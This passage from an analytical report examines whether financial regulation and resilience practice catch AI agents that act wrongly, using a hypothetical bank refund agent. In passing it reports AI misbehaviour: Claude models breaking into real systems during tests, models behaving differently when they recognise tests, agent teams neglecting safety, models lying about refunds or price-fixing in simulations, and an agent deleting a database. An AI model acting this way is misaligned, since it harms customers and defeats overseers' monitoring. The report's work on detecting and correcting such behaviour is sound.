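The Senior Managers Regime gives each senior manager at a financial firm written responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019. The PRA used it to fine TSB's former chief information officer.

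The FCA has reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers even when the firm uses an AI agent, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

Whether a manager is penalised for the refund agent's errors depends on what counts as reasonable. A manager who had the agent tested before launch, ordered quarterly reviews and read the complaints figures might well have done enough, and in that case would face no penalty for 90 days of wrong refusals. The regime still gives managers a personal reason to set stricter limits than the rules require, but those most likely to do so already suspect that an agent could go wrong in this way.

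The regime is also getting lighter. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* sets out reforms meant to reduce the regime's burden on firms, and the FCA and PRA published their own final rule changes on 22 April 2026.

### Rules for models

Banks have long used statistical models, for example to decide who gets a loan, and regulators expect them to manage the risk that a model is wrong. In the UK the main text is the PRA's SS1/23, which took effect on 17 May 2024. Its definition of a model is broad enough to include the language model inside an AI agent. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the Bank of England described SS1/23's principles as technology-neutral but said they deliberately include factors relevant to AI. The Bank planned to build on them in 2026.

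Under SS1/23, the bank would list the agent in its model inventory and rate its importance. People independent of the agent's developers would test it. The bank would then monitor the agent's performance against thresholds and restrict its use if it fell short.

This is the closest of the regimes here to an impact tolerance for wrong decisions. A bank could allow its agent to refuse no more than 0.5% of valid claims. The refund agent refuses 1.25%, so accurate monitoring would show a breach at once. But the threshold limits only the rate of wrong refusals, so an agent that stayed at exactly 0.5% would wrongly refuse 40 claims a day, worth £2.92 million over a year, without breaching it.

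SS1/23 applies only to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital, so many smaller banks are outside it.

In the United States, by contrast, new guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI models, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the law firm Davis Polk. The Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued the guidance, *SR 26-2*, on 17 April 2026 to replace SR 11-7, which had been in place since 2011. It still covers other AI models and is aimed at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

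Oddly, the guidance therefore applies when a large American bank uses an older machine-learning model to decide refunds, but no longer applies if the bank replaces that model with an AI agent that can do more and is harder to predict.

Banks are still expected to control the tools that the guidance excludes. A footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* says their own risk management and governance should determine the controls. American consumer law also still protects people whose refunds a bank wrongly refuses. But bankers must now work out much of this for themselves, as American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues. The agencies promised to ask the industry for information about AI models, but CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned on 9 July.

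Including agents in the guidance would have had a limited effect anyway. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), supervisors will criticise a bank for departing from it only when weak risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

### Capital for operational losses

Banks must hold capital against operational risk, and the Basel Committee's definition of that risk doesn't require an outage. If the bank compensates customers affected by the refund agent, the compensation is an operational loss, whether the cause was misalignment or a broken scanner.

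The committee's current formula starts from the size of the bank's business and adjusts the result for its past losses:

capital = B × ln(e − 1 + (L / B)^0.8)

B is a charge based on the bank's income and activity. L is 15 times its average annual operational losses over the past ten years. If a bank has a B of €720 million and average losses of €48 million a year, L is also €720 million, so the logarithm equals 1 and the bank holds €720 million.

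Adding €2 million of redress, roughly what the refund agent's customers are owed, raises the ten-year average by €0.2 million, L by €3 million and the capital requirement by about €0.9 million. That is a very weak incentive for a bank of this size.

The UK formula will contain no such incentive. The PRA's version, due on 1 January 2027, fixes the logarithm's value at 1, so past losses don't affect the result. The EU made the same choice. Supervisors can still require more capital from a particular bank if they think its controls are poor.

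Capital rules also measure the bank's losses, not its customers', so the wrong refusals don't count until the bank accepts that it owes redress. Capital rules help ensure that a bank can pay for its mistakes, but UK regulators had already judged this insufficient when they created the resilience rules.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on AI uses it classes as high-risk. In finance, these include judging whether a person is creditworthy, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. Deciding refunds at a bank isn't on the list, so most of these duties would not apply to the refund agent.

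The AI Act's rules would apply to an agent that wrongly turned down loan applicants. Its developer would have to state how accurate it is, design it so that people can oversee and stop it, and keep monitoring it after it goes on sale. The bank using it would also have to monitor it, and suspend its use if it found that the agent might endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. For banks, though, the Act treats the monitoring duty as met if they comply with the governance rules in financial services law, so this duty would not fill a gap in those rules.

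The developer must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and sooner in the most serious cases. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Discrimination by the lending agent against an ethnic group would probably count, but turning down one good applicant in eighty with no such pattern probably wouldn't.

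These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act also does not apply to a UK bank that serves only UK customers.

### What the Mills Review found

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, then a senior FCA official, to examine how AI might change retail finance by 2030. In July, Mills (2026) concluded in *AI and the future of retail financial services* that the regulatory framework was sound but would come under strain as AI systems gained autonomy.

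The review describes five levels of AI autonomy, based on what people still do. At the first three, a person uses AI as a tool, works alongside it or decides whether to follow its recommendations. At the fourth, the AI prepares actions and a person approves them. At the fifth, the AI acts within set boundaries while a person observes. The table simplifies the review's grades for three of the regimes it assessed.

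| Regime | Person decides (levels 1–3) | Person approves (level 4) | Person observes (level 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Operates effectively | Increasing complexity | Pressure point |
| Consumer Duty | Operates effectively | Increasing complexity | Pressure point |
| Operational resilience | Increasing complexity | Pressure point | Potential system-level failure |

The refund agent belongs at level 5. One of the review's examples for that level is an AI system that resolves customers' requests from start to finish while people review quality checks and complaints. In the FCA's own review, Mills expects this kind of agent to put pressure on both the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, which the sceptic relies on to deal with wrong action. Mills warns that customers may suffer harm before they are aware of it, and that managers may struggle to show that anyone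 had meaningful control.

The grades are judgements rather than measurements, and they draw on 140 written submissions and many meetings. Mills found broad support for keeping the existing regimes. Firms wanted clearer explanations of how the rules apply, but that is not quite evidence that the rules work.

Operational resilience gets the worst grades, but for a different reason. The review traces the strain to risks that many firms share:

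- An outage, security breach or decline in quality at one AI provider could affect every firm that relies on it.
- Firms using similar models could all make the same decision at once, such as withdrawing from one group of customers.
- Regulators may not see how much the sector depends on a few providers until something goes wrong.

One bank's refund agent refusing one valid claim in eighty fits none of these risks, which the review describes as affecting the whole system rather than single firms. The review also describes impact tolerances in terms of how long a disruption may last.

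The Mills review does address wrong action. It warns that AI output can be plausible without being correct, and names paying a claim as a decision where controls matter most. It also recommends that the FCA strengthen its expectations of firms, including controls that detect when a system moves outside expected bounds. It treats all this as a matter of conduct and model governance. The review therefore agrees with the sceptic about which rules should deal with the refund agent, but implies that those rules aren't yet demanding enough.

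The review's most useful idea for this case is that the regulator should compare firms. When a widely used model changes its behaviour, each firm may see a change in its own results that is too small to act on. A rise in refusals from 20% to 21% looks like noise at one bank, but not when ten banks see it in the same week. The FCA has since announced plans to automate more of its supervision and intervene faster, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. Comparing firms would help much less if only one bank's agent had the problem.

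### The FCA's decision not to write AI rules

The FCA does not plan extra regulations for AI. It argues that existing frameworks already reduce many of the risks, and that principles suit a technology that changes quickly better than detailed rules do. SR 26-2 supports this view, because American regulators defined its scope by technology and left agents out, whereas the Consumer Duty covered agents from the start without mentioning them.

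In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026), MPs on the Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA for a "wait and see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. They called on the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on consumer protection and on managers' accountability for AI. They also called on the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests.

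*Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* (Financial Institutions News, 2026) reports that all three authorities rejected the criticism and replied that existing frameworks already apply to AI. Their replies also show that work is still in progress. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the Financial Policy Committee had asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

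The FCA has since produced some of the guidance. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice. In late November the FCA added *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms.

The November page is mostly about agents that act for consumers. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) describes the FCA's main worry as agents that go beyond giving information and start to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. Firms must work out which of these activities need authorisation and consider their own operational resilience. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) points out that technology companies could be regulated too.

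*FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA also wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers. That is sensible, but restricting what an agent may do, such as capping the claims it decides at £500, does not limit the harm it may cause.

### A limit, a deadline and a test

Impact tolerances give a bank a limit, a deadline and a test for outages. The table shows whether conduct, model and AI rules do the same for AI systems that act wrongly.

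| Regime | Does it set a limit on harm in advance? | Does it set a deadline for stopping the harm? | Does the bank test both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Duty | No figure, only a duty to avoid foreseeable harm | No | No, it monitors outcomes |
| Senior Managers Regime | No | No | No |
| SS1/23 | Partly, through thresholds for a model's performance | No | It tests the model, not how quickly the bank would stop it |
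| SR 26-2 | Excludes agents | Excludes agents | Excludes agents |
| Operational risk capital | No, it requires money to cover losses | No | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | No, though the developer must state the system's accuracy | No, only a deadline for reporting | The developer tests the system before sale |

The rules for algorithmic trading, a narrower field, come closest to all three. They require firms to set limits on their systems and be able to cancel all their orders at once.

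The third premise is therefore wrong if it means that no other rule forbids what the refund agent does. In the UK, the Consumer Duty forbids it, requires the bank to look for it and makes the bank repay customers, and the Senior Managers Regime gives a named person a reason to care. But these rules do not cover the time before anyone notices. A bank that monitors quarterly could discover the problem on day 90, stop the agent that afternoon and repay everyone. It would then have a reasonable case that it had followed every rule, even though it had never had to decide whether 9,000 wrong refusals was too many.

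A sceptic could accept that this gap exists and still see no need for a new regime. The FCA could probably close most of it under the existing Consumer Duty. For instance, it could ask each bank that lets an AI agent decide claims how many wrong refusals it would tolerate and how it knows it would stop the agent before reaching that number. The bank could then include the answers in its impact tolerance for the service. Neither step needs new legislation, but the bank would have to be able to count wrong refusals as they happen.

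## Why wrong action takes longer to notice than an outage

In the refund example, the bank takes 90 days to notice that its agent is refusing valid claims and six hours to stop it. The first period is the detection time, which runs from the first wrong action until someone recognises that the system is acting wrongly. The second is the containment time. The agent wrongly refuses about 9,000 claims during the detection time and about 25 during the containment time, so halving the containment time would spare only about a dozen customers.

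Outages are usually easy to notice. A customer who can't log in knows that something has failed, as TSB's customers did. A monitoring program can also detect an outage by sending the service a test request every few seconds and alerting staff if no reply comes back. The program doesn't need a correct answer to compare the reply against.

Noticing a wrong refusal requires knowing the right answer. The 100 customers whose valid claims were refused get the same letter, just as promptly, as the 2,000 whose claims were invalid. Many of them can't tell whether the bank's rules allowed the refusal. An employee who reads the letters can't tell either without checking the receipts.

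### Horizon

The UK Post Office's Horizon system shows how long a system can keep producing wrong results. Horizon is accounting software, supplied by Fujitsu, that post office branches use. Most branches are run by sub-postmasters, who work under contract, and the Post Office held them liable for money missing from their accounts. The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report (2025) found that bugs in Horizon sometimes made accounts show losses that had never happened.

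| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before September 1999 | Some Fujitsu employees discover that Horizon can produce false losses and gains |
| About September 1999 | The Post Office starts installing Horizon, and sub-postmasters begin to complain almost at once |
| 2000 to autumn 2013 | The Post Office prosecutes people in England and Wales using Horizon data |
| 2009 | Sub-postmasters form a campaign group, the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance |
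| 2010 | A new version replaces the first and also produces false losses |
| 2019 | A High Court judge accepts the main arguments of about 555 claimants |

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry began in September 2020 and gained statutory powers in June 2021, according to its timeline. It estimates that courts across the UK convicted about 1,000 people on evidence that included Horizon data. About 10,000 people are eligible for compensation. The families of 13 people who took their own lives attribute the deaths to false shortfalls. The inquiry considers this a real possibility but could not confirm it.

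Branches used Horizon throughout the twenty years between the first installations and the court's judgments. Complaints did not reliably reveal the software's faults. Some shortfalls were real, because branch staff do make mistakes, so a complaint about the software was hard to tell from an excuse. When a sub-postmaster disputed Horizon's figures, the Post Office relied on the same figures to decide whether the loss was real, and maintained that they were always accurate.

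The way cases ended also hid the problem. Sub-postmasters whom the Post Office suspended and later reinstated had usually accepted liability for the shortfall. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry thinks that lawyers advised many defendants to plead guilty to false accounting, because a conviction for theft would probably have meant prison. Anyone who counted repayments and guilty pleas would have concluded that the losses were real. The 50 to 60 people whom prosecutors failed to convict were evidence against that conclusion, but there were only about four a year.

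The Horizon case also shows a weakness in the definition of detection time. Some Fujitsu employees recognised the fault before the first branch used the system, so on a literal reading the detection time was zero. But recognising a fault helps only if someone with the power to act hears about it and believes it. The inquiry concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that Horizon could make such errors. Arguably, this was a refusal to listen, and better monitoring would have changed nothing.

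The Post Office could deny for twenty years that its system was reporting false losses because each one looked like an ordinary shortfall. It could hardly have denied an outage that left its branches unable to trade. Bank customers seeking refunds are in some ways worse placed to complain than sub-postmasters, who could at least count the cash in the till. The customers have only the bank's word for what its refund rules allow.

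### What firms watch

In the October survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 85% of firms said they routinely track user feedback, but only 39% track the impact on customers and 34% track risk metrics. Fewer than half have an incident playbook, which gives staff instructions to follow when something goes wrong.

User feedback works well for the agents that most of these firms have. A programmer whose coding assistant writes bad code usually finds out when the code fails. Feedback works badly for refunds, because the customers best placed to give it can't tell that the agent was wrong. The 39% may look worse than it is, since few of the firms had agents dealing with customers. A firm whose only agent summarises meetings has little customer impact to track.

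A greater concern is that more firms seem to have written AI policies than set up checks. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that completed the full survey had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026) reports that several participants thought risk management should put more emphasis on testing and monitoring what AI systems produce. AI agents had made them doubt the usual safeguard of keeping a person involved in each decision.

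A playbook can shorten detection as well as containment. The employee who notices a few odd refusals on day 30 needs to know whom to tell, and that person needs instructions to check old claims. Otherwise the suspicion may go no further, and detection takes longer.

### Checking decisions at random

The obvious way to find wrong decisions is to have people recheck some of them. If a share p of decisions is wrong and reviewers check n at random, the chance that they miss every error is

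(1 − p)ⁿ

A 95% chance of finding at least one error takes about 3/p checks, where p is the error rate, so an error that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many checks. The times in the table are based on ten minutes per check.

| What reviewers check | Share that is wrong | Checks needed | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| All decisions | 0.1% | 2,995 | 500 hours |
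| Refusals only | 4.8% | 62 | 10 hours |
| Refusals only, when reviewers recognise half the errors | 2.4% in effect | 125 | 21 hours |

All of the refund agent's errors are among its 2,100 daily refusals, so checking only refusals takes about a fifth of the work of checking every decision. But it would miss an agent that approved refunds too easily.

Knowing which customers to check helps even more. Suppose again that all the wrong refusals fall on customers with foreign-language receipts, who submit 200 valid claims and 50 invalid ones a day. The agent refuses 150 of their claims, and two thirds of those refusals are wrong. Checking three of those refusals would be enough, but only for a bank that already had a reason to look at that group.

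Finding one error doesn't prove that anything has changed, because a bank's staff made mistakes too. If the bank checks 300 of the agent's decisions and finds three errors, it has measured an error rate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. If staff used to get 0.5% wrong, the bank can't yet conclude that the agent is worse. It needs thousands of checks, or a different method, to tell.

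### Counting refusals

The bank could also avoid judging individual claims and simply count refusals. Before the agent went wrong, the bank refused 2,000 of its 10,000 daily claims. If each claim has a 20% chance of refusal, independently of the others, the daily total varies around 2,000 with a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 40

An extra 100 refusals in one day is therefore 2.5 standard deviations above normal. A day that high would happen by chance about twice a year, so a manager could reasonably ignore it. Over five days the excess grows to 500, but the standard deviation grows only to about 89 because random ups and downs partly cancel. The excess is then 5.6 standard deviations, which would happen by chance less than once in 50 million five-day periods.

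Suppose the bank sets an alarm at three standard deviations over each five-day period. The alarm would go off falsely about once in ten years and have a better than 99% chance of catching the refund agent in its first five days. Customers would lose about £100,000 instead of £1.8 million. The bank already has the data, so in theory this answers the fourth premise at little cost.

The calculation assumes that the mix of claims is stable, that the bank knows its earlier refusal rate and that decisions are independent, but these assumptions are unlikely to all hold in practice.

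First, the mix of claims can change. If the share of bad claims naturally moves up or down by about one percentage point from day to day, the daily standard deviation of refusals rises from 40 to about 108. The agent's 100 extra refusals a day are then within normal daily variation, and an excess of 5.6 standard deviations takes about 36 days to build up instead of five. If bad claims rise to 21% and stay there, perhaps because fraudsters have discovered the service, the bank can't distinguish this from a misaligned agent by the total number of refusals, however long it waits.

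It is also doubtful that the decisions are independent. When an airline fails, hundreds of customers send nearly identical claims, and an agent will probably decide most of them the same way. If claims arrive in groups of ten that all get the same answer, the standard deviation rises to about 126, and five days of extra refusals amount to only 1.8 standard deviations. Human staff would probably disagree with one another more often, so more of their errors would cancel out.

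These problems are a reason to combine the two methods. A jump in the total shows the bank when to look, and checking a few hundred recent refusals can then show whether the claims were bad.

The bank can count complaints in the same way. Suppose one in fifty customers with bad claims complains anyway, which makes 40 complaints on a normal day, and the agent's errors add five more. Daily complaints vary by about six, so nobody would notice the difference in a day. Over 15 days, the excess reaches about three standard deviations. The bank would see this only if it counted complaints about refused refunds separately, but it would then notice the problem much sooner than day 90.

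### What breaks these methods

Both methods are suited to finding errors that happen often. Suppose a payments agent also makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets only one in 100,000 wrong, but each error sends £200,000 to the wrong account. It makes one such error every ten days, which costs £20,000 a day on average, the same as the refund agent. Reviewers who check 300 random decisions a day would take about 11 months on average to find one, and the daily totals would hardly move. The bank could do much better by checking every large payment. But to use this approach, the bank has to know in advance which actions could cause large losses, which is harder for an agent that can write software or send emails.

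Anthropic's search for cases in which Claude models broke into real systems shows how hard wrong actions can be to find. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. This scan missed the January case because, according to Anthropic, it relied on an AI agent's search that overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff found that set only while collecting transcripts for METR. In the wider search that followed, a first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. Only seven runs were involved in the incidents, so a random check of 3,000 of the 481 million transcripts would have had about a one in 23,000 chance of including any of them.

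A bank can also take its baseline from the agent's own decisions. If the refund agent favoured low payouts from its first day and the bank treated the first month as normal, 2,100 refusals a day would never set off an alarm. Figures from before the agent was introduced would help, but managers might welcome a rise in refusals from 20% to 21% as a sign that the agent was better at spotting fraud.

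Updating the baseline regularly can hide a gradual rise in errors. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses one more claim each day than the day before, and the bank compares each day's refusals with the average of the previous 30 days. Each day's total is only about 15 above that average, well within the normal variation of 40. After 100 days the agent is refusing 100 valid claims a day, and the comparison has never shown anything unusual.

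The bank can get around the baseline problem by sending the agent test claims whose correct answers it already knows. But a model may behave better on claims that look like tests than on real ones. If the agent recognised 300 valid claims as tests and paid them all, the bank would conclude with 95% confidence that the agent wrongly refused fewer than 1% of valid claims, even if the real figure was 1.25%.

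The UK AI Security Institute found that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Anthropic's audits look for signs that a model is aware of being tested, both inside the model and in what it writes. A judge linked this awareness to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32% of those for Opus 5 (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the models' behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a bank can't simply correct its test results for the effect.

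An agent's suspicion that it is being tested does much less damage to checks on real decisions. When a reviewer picks a refusal from last week, the agent has already made it, with no sign that anyone would review it. Counting refusals has the same advantage. The reviewer still has to check the receipts, because the agent's written reasons may be persuasive but wrong.

### When each agent leaves the checking to others

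A bank might split refund work among several agents, with one reading the receipt, another applying the rules and a third writing to the customer. Each could do its part properly while none checked whether people with valid claims got their money.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of failure on Claude models. They asked a single agent, or a team of one manager and eight coders, to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was meant to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to catch at least 27 of them to meet the safety target. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and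 discharging everyone else at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

Teams usually made less safe choices than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for software built by teams than for software built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

The main reason seems to be that agents in teams stuck to their assigned parts. Teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, so they discovered less often that it would miss patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to try to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term psychologists use for bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. They point out that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, because an agent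 that takes initiative everywhere can also do harm.

Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on safety. The gap shrank to about 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the software, found the harm and tried to fix it. An AI model classified these behaviours from the transcripts. It had to support each finding with a quotation, but it also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its classifications.

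The explanation was weaker on a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, where the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the sepsis task, had the smallest on this one, at 3 points. A bank therefore can't assume a team that did well on one job will do well on another.

Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat and having agents review one another's work. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't close the gap either. The most effective remedy was to put one coder in charge of safety, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write a safety document for the whole team. The document hardly affected how often agents tested the software, but it seems to have made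 them more cautious. Even with both measures, teams on Opus 4.6 were about 8 points behind a single agent on the news task.

For refunds, the equivalent would be one agent or employee assigned to check whether valid claims get paid, with the authority to reopen any decision. An employee is probably safer, because Srinivasan and colleagues were trying to bring teams back to the standard of a single well-behaved agent, and the refund agent refuses valid claims even when it works alone.

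## Why backup and failover do not correct a wrong goal

Once someone at the bank notices that the refund agent is refusing valid claims, the bank can use the recovery methods it built for outages. It can switch to a second copy of the agent (failover), restore a backup, change supplier, go back to an earlier version or have staff decide claims by hand. But the agent is still running, so replacing it helps only if the replacement decides claims differently.

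### A second copy

Failover helps only if the spare doesn't share the fault. A power cut usually leaves a data centre in another city running. A second copy of the refund agent would take over within seconds, but it would go on refusing valid claims because it has the same model and instructions.

The bank could instead run three copies on every claim and follow the majority. If each copy wrongly refuses a valid claim with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least two of them do so is

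3p² − 2p³

The agent refuses one valid claim in eighty, or 100 a day. If every valid claim carried the same risk, having copies of the agent vote would cut that to about four a day. But a preference for low payouts causes errors mostly on particular claims, such as those with a faded receipt, and the copies all tend to refuse those claims.

| How often one copy refuses a given valid claim | How often a majority of three refuses it |
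|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 97.2% |
| 100% | 100% |

Voting therefore removes occasional errors and makes consistent ones slightly worse. If the agent always refuses 90 of the 100 claims and gets the other ten wrong by chance, voting corrects nearly all of the ten but none of the 90.

Using models from different developers should help more, because they are less likely to make the same errors, and staff could examine the claims on which the models disagree. But models from different developers can still act wrongly in the same way. Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, for example, both refused refunds when they ran simulated vending machines for profit.

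### Restoring from a backup

A backup is useful if the bank knows when things were last right and if restoring the data repairs the damage. Both were true of the database that Replit's agent deleted.

For the refund agent, a recovery point objective of fifteen minutes guarantees only that the bank has a very recent copy of its records, including almost 90 days of wrong refusals. A copy from before day 1 would not contain those refusals, but it would also lack records of the 711,000 valid claims, worth £142.2 million, that the agent correctly paid. If the bank restored that copy, it could easily pay some of those customers twice. Restoring the agent's files would bring back the same model with the same preference.

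### Switching supplier

Changing supplier works only if a substitute exists, the bank can move to it quickly, and it doesn't depend on the same underlying technology.

According to DIGIT, the October survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found that outside suppliers provided 39% of the firms' AI systems and 53% of those the firms considered highly material. The three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships firms reported. Firms had tested exit plans for only 35% of the supplier relationships they rated both highly critical and hard to replace. The sample is small, so these percentages are a rough guide to the sector.

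The 79% figure is more worrying for outages than for wrong decisions. If one of the three cloud providers fails, many firms lose service at once. But decisions such as who gets a refund come from the model, and a bank can move the same model from one cloud to another without changing those decisions.

Firms also share models. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. These shares add up to well over 100%, so many firms already use more than one developer, which should make switching easier. But a bank may not know which model it is buying. *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a research paper from the Dubai Financial Services Authority, which regulates Dubai's international financial centre, warns that a firm buying from several suppliers may still depend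 on a single model or a single provider's computers. A bank that replaced one company's refund agent with another's might therefore get the same model.

Most businesses in a survey covered by Woollacott (2026), in *Nine-in-ten businesses can't ditch their cloud provider*, said changing cloud provider would take weeks or months. If the refund bank took 30 days to switch and left the agent running meanwhile, it would wrongly refuse another 3,000 claims, worth £600,000. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 cyber stress test* (2025), wholesale payment services can be so complex and bespoke that firms may be unable to replace or move them.

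Even testing an exit plan mostly shows that the service will run on the new supplier's systems. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* for 2026 similarly explores disruption at a cloud provider and other suppliers, and the Bank plans to publish its findings in summer 2027. The findings should reveal a good deal about what happens when a supplier stops operating, but probably much less about what happens when a supplier's model misjudges claims.

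### Going back to an earlier version

Rollback works better against a wrong goal than other recovery methods do. If an update on day 1 introduced the preference for low payouts, and the bank still has the previous version, the bank can stop the wrong refusals within minutes of recognising them.

The older version can also help the bank find the customers who lost money. Otherwise, staff would have to review all 189,000 refusals by hand, which would take 31,500 hours. If the bank reran those claims through the older version and it classified them correctly, it would mark about 9,000 as valid, and staff could check those in 1,500 hours. In practice the older version would make some mistakes, so the list would be longer and would miss a few customers.

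All this assumes that the preference is new. If the agent has favoured low payouts since its first day at the bank, the bank has no good version to restore. An older model is also not always safer. Claude Opus 4.7 lied about refunds in Andon Labs' simulation, while its successor's only remaining misconduct was price-fixing.

The bank also needs control over updates, and many firms have little. Some firms in the October survey reported that suppliers' updates go live automatically, though too few answered in enough detail to show how common this is. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members discussing suppliers' updates that often came at short notice, and firms' limited view of changes in a model's performance. A bank in that position may not know that anything changed on day 1. Even if it does, it can't return to the old version if the supplier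 has withdrawn it.

### What the bank can undo

Stopping the agent prevents new harm, but the bank has already sent refusals, payments and letters. How far it can reverse them varies a lot.

| What the agent did | Can the bank reverse it? | What the bank needs |
|---|---|---|
| Refused a valid claim | Mostly, by paying late | The claim, the receipts and a way to reach the customer |
| Paid an invalid claim | Only if it can recover the money | The recipient's details, and speed |
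| Sent a misleading letter | No, but it can send a correction | A copy of the letter |
| Recorded a valid claim as invalid | Yes, in its own database | A log of every other system that used the entry |

The refund agent's errors are fairly easy to reverse because the bank still has the money. If an agent had wrongly paid out £1.8 million, the bank would have to try to recover it from thousands of people, some of whom would have spent their share.

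Cassidy argues in *Why AI agent recoverability is vital for business resilience* that monitoring tools and guardrails don't address what happens after a mistake, and that firms should be able to return to a clean state within minutes. Cassidy works for Rubrik, which sells data recovery software, so this is partly a sales argument. It still holds for Cassidy's examples, an agent that deletes the wrong records or pushes a faulty update through a workflow, because both happen inside the firm's own systems. But software cannot reverse a customer's decision to give up on a claim, which happens outside those systems.

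Complete logs make it much easier for the bank to correct the cases it can reverse. For each claim, the log should contain the documents the agent read, its instructions, the model version, the decision and everything the agent sent out. Without the original receipts, for instance, the bank couldn't rerun old claims through an earlier version of the model and would have to ask 189,000 people to resend their evidence.

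### Stopping or continuing

If the bank has no sound version to go back to, it can switch the agent off and have staff decide claims. If they can handle 2,000 a day and 10,000 arrive, the backlog grows by 8,000 a day and reaches 40,000 after five days.

Customers would notice quickly. A claim that arrives t days after the switch-off would have 8,000t others ahead of it. Staff clear 2,000 a day, so if they take the oldest claims first, it would wait 4t days. A customer who applies six hours after the switch-off would wait a day, and one who applies on the evening of the fifth day would wait almost three weeks if the agent stayed off.

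The resilience rules make switching the agent off look bad. Under a tolerance that allows capacity below 95% for no more than 24 hours, the misaligned agent never causes a breach, but switching it off cuts capacity to 20% and causes one the next day. SS1/21 accepts that suspending a service can do less harm than continuing it, but the manager who suspends it would still have to explain an outage to the board.

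Sometimes the manager would be wrong to suspend it, or at least to suspend it for long. Each day that the agent stays off spares customers £20,000 in wrong refusals, and leaves another 6,400 people with valid claims waiting. Suppose that each day's wait costs each of them £1 in interest and trouble, that staff make no mistakes, and that a corrected agent clears the backlog as soon as it returns. Over T days, the two amounts are:

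- wrong refusals avoided: £20,000 × T
- cost of waiting: £3,200 × T²

The cost of waiting grows with the square of the time because the queue keeps lengthening. After five days, waiting has cost £80,000 against £100,000 in avoided refusals, so stopping was worthwhile. After ten days, the figures are £320,000 and £200,000, so by then stopping costs more than it saves. The two are equal at about six days. The £1 used for the cost of waiting is invented, and a bank that set it at £3 would break even after two days.

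A bank that knows what kind of error the agent makes has a much better option. All the wrong decisions are refusals, so the agent could go on approving claims while staff decide every claim it would refuse. Staff would receive 2,100 claims a day and can handle 2,000, so the backlog after five days would be 500 instead of 40,000. But the bank would have to trust the approvals of an agent it has just found to be pursuing a wrong aim, so it would be sensible to check a sample of them as well.

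### How much human capacity to keep

If the bank can't trust the agent at all, it needs enough people to do most of the agent's work. The table assumes that the agent is off for five days, that each claim takes ten minutes and that each person works seven hours a day, so one person can handle 42 claims a day.

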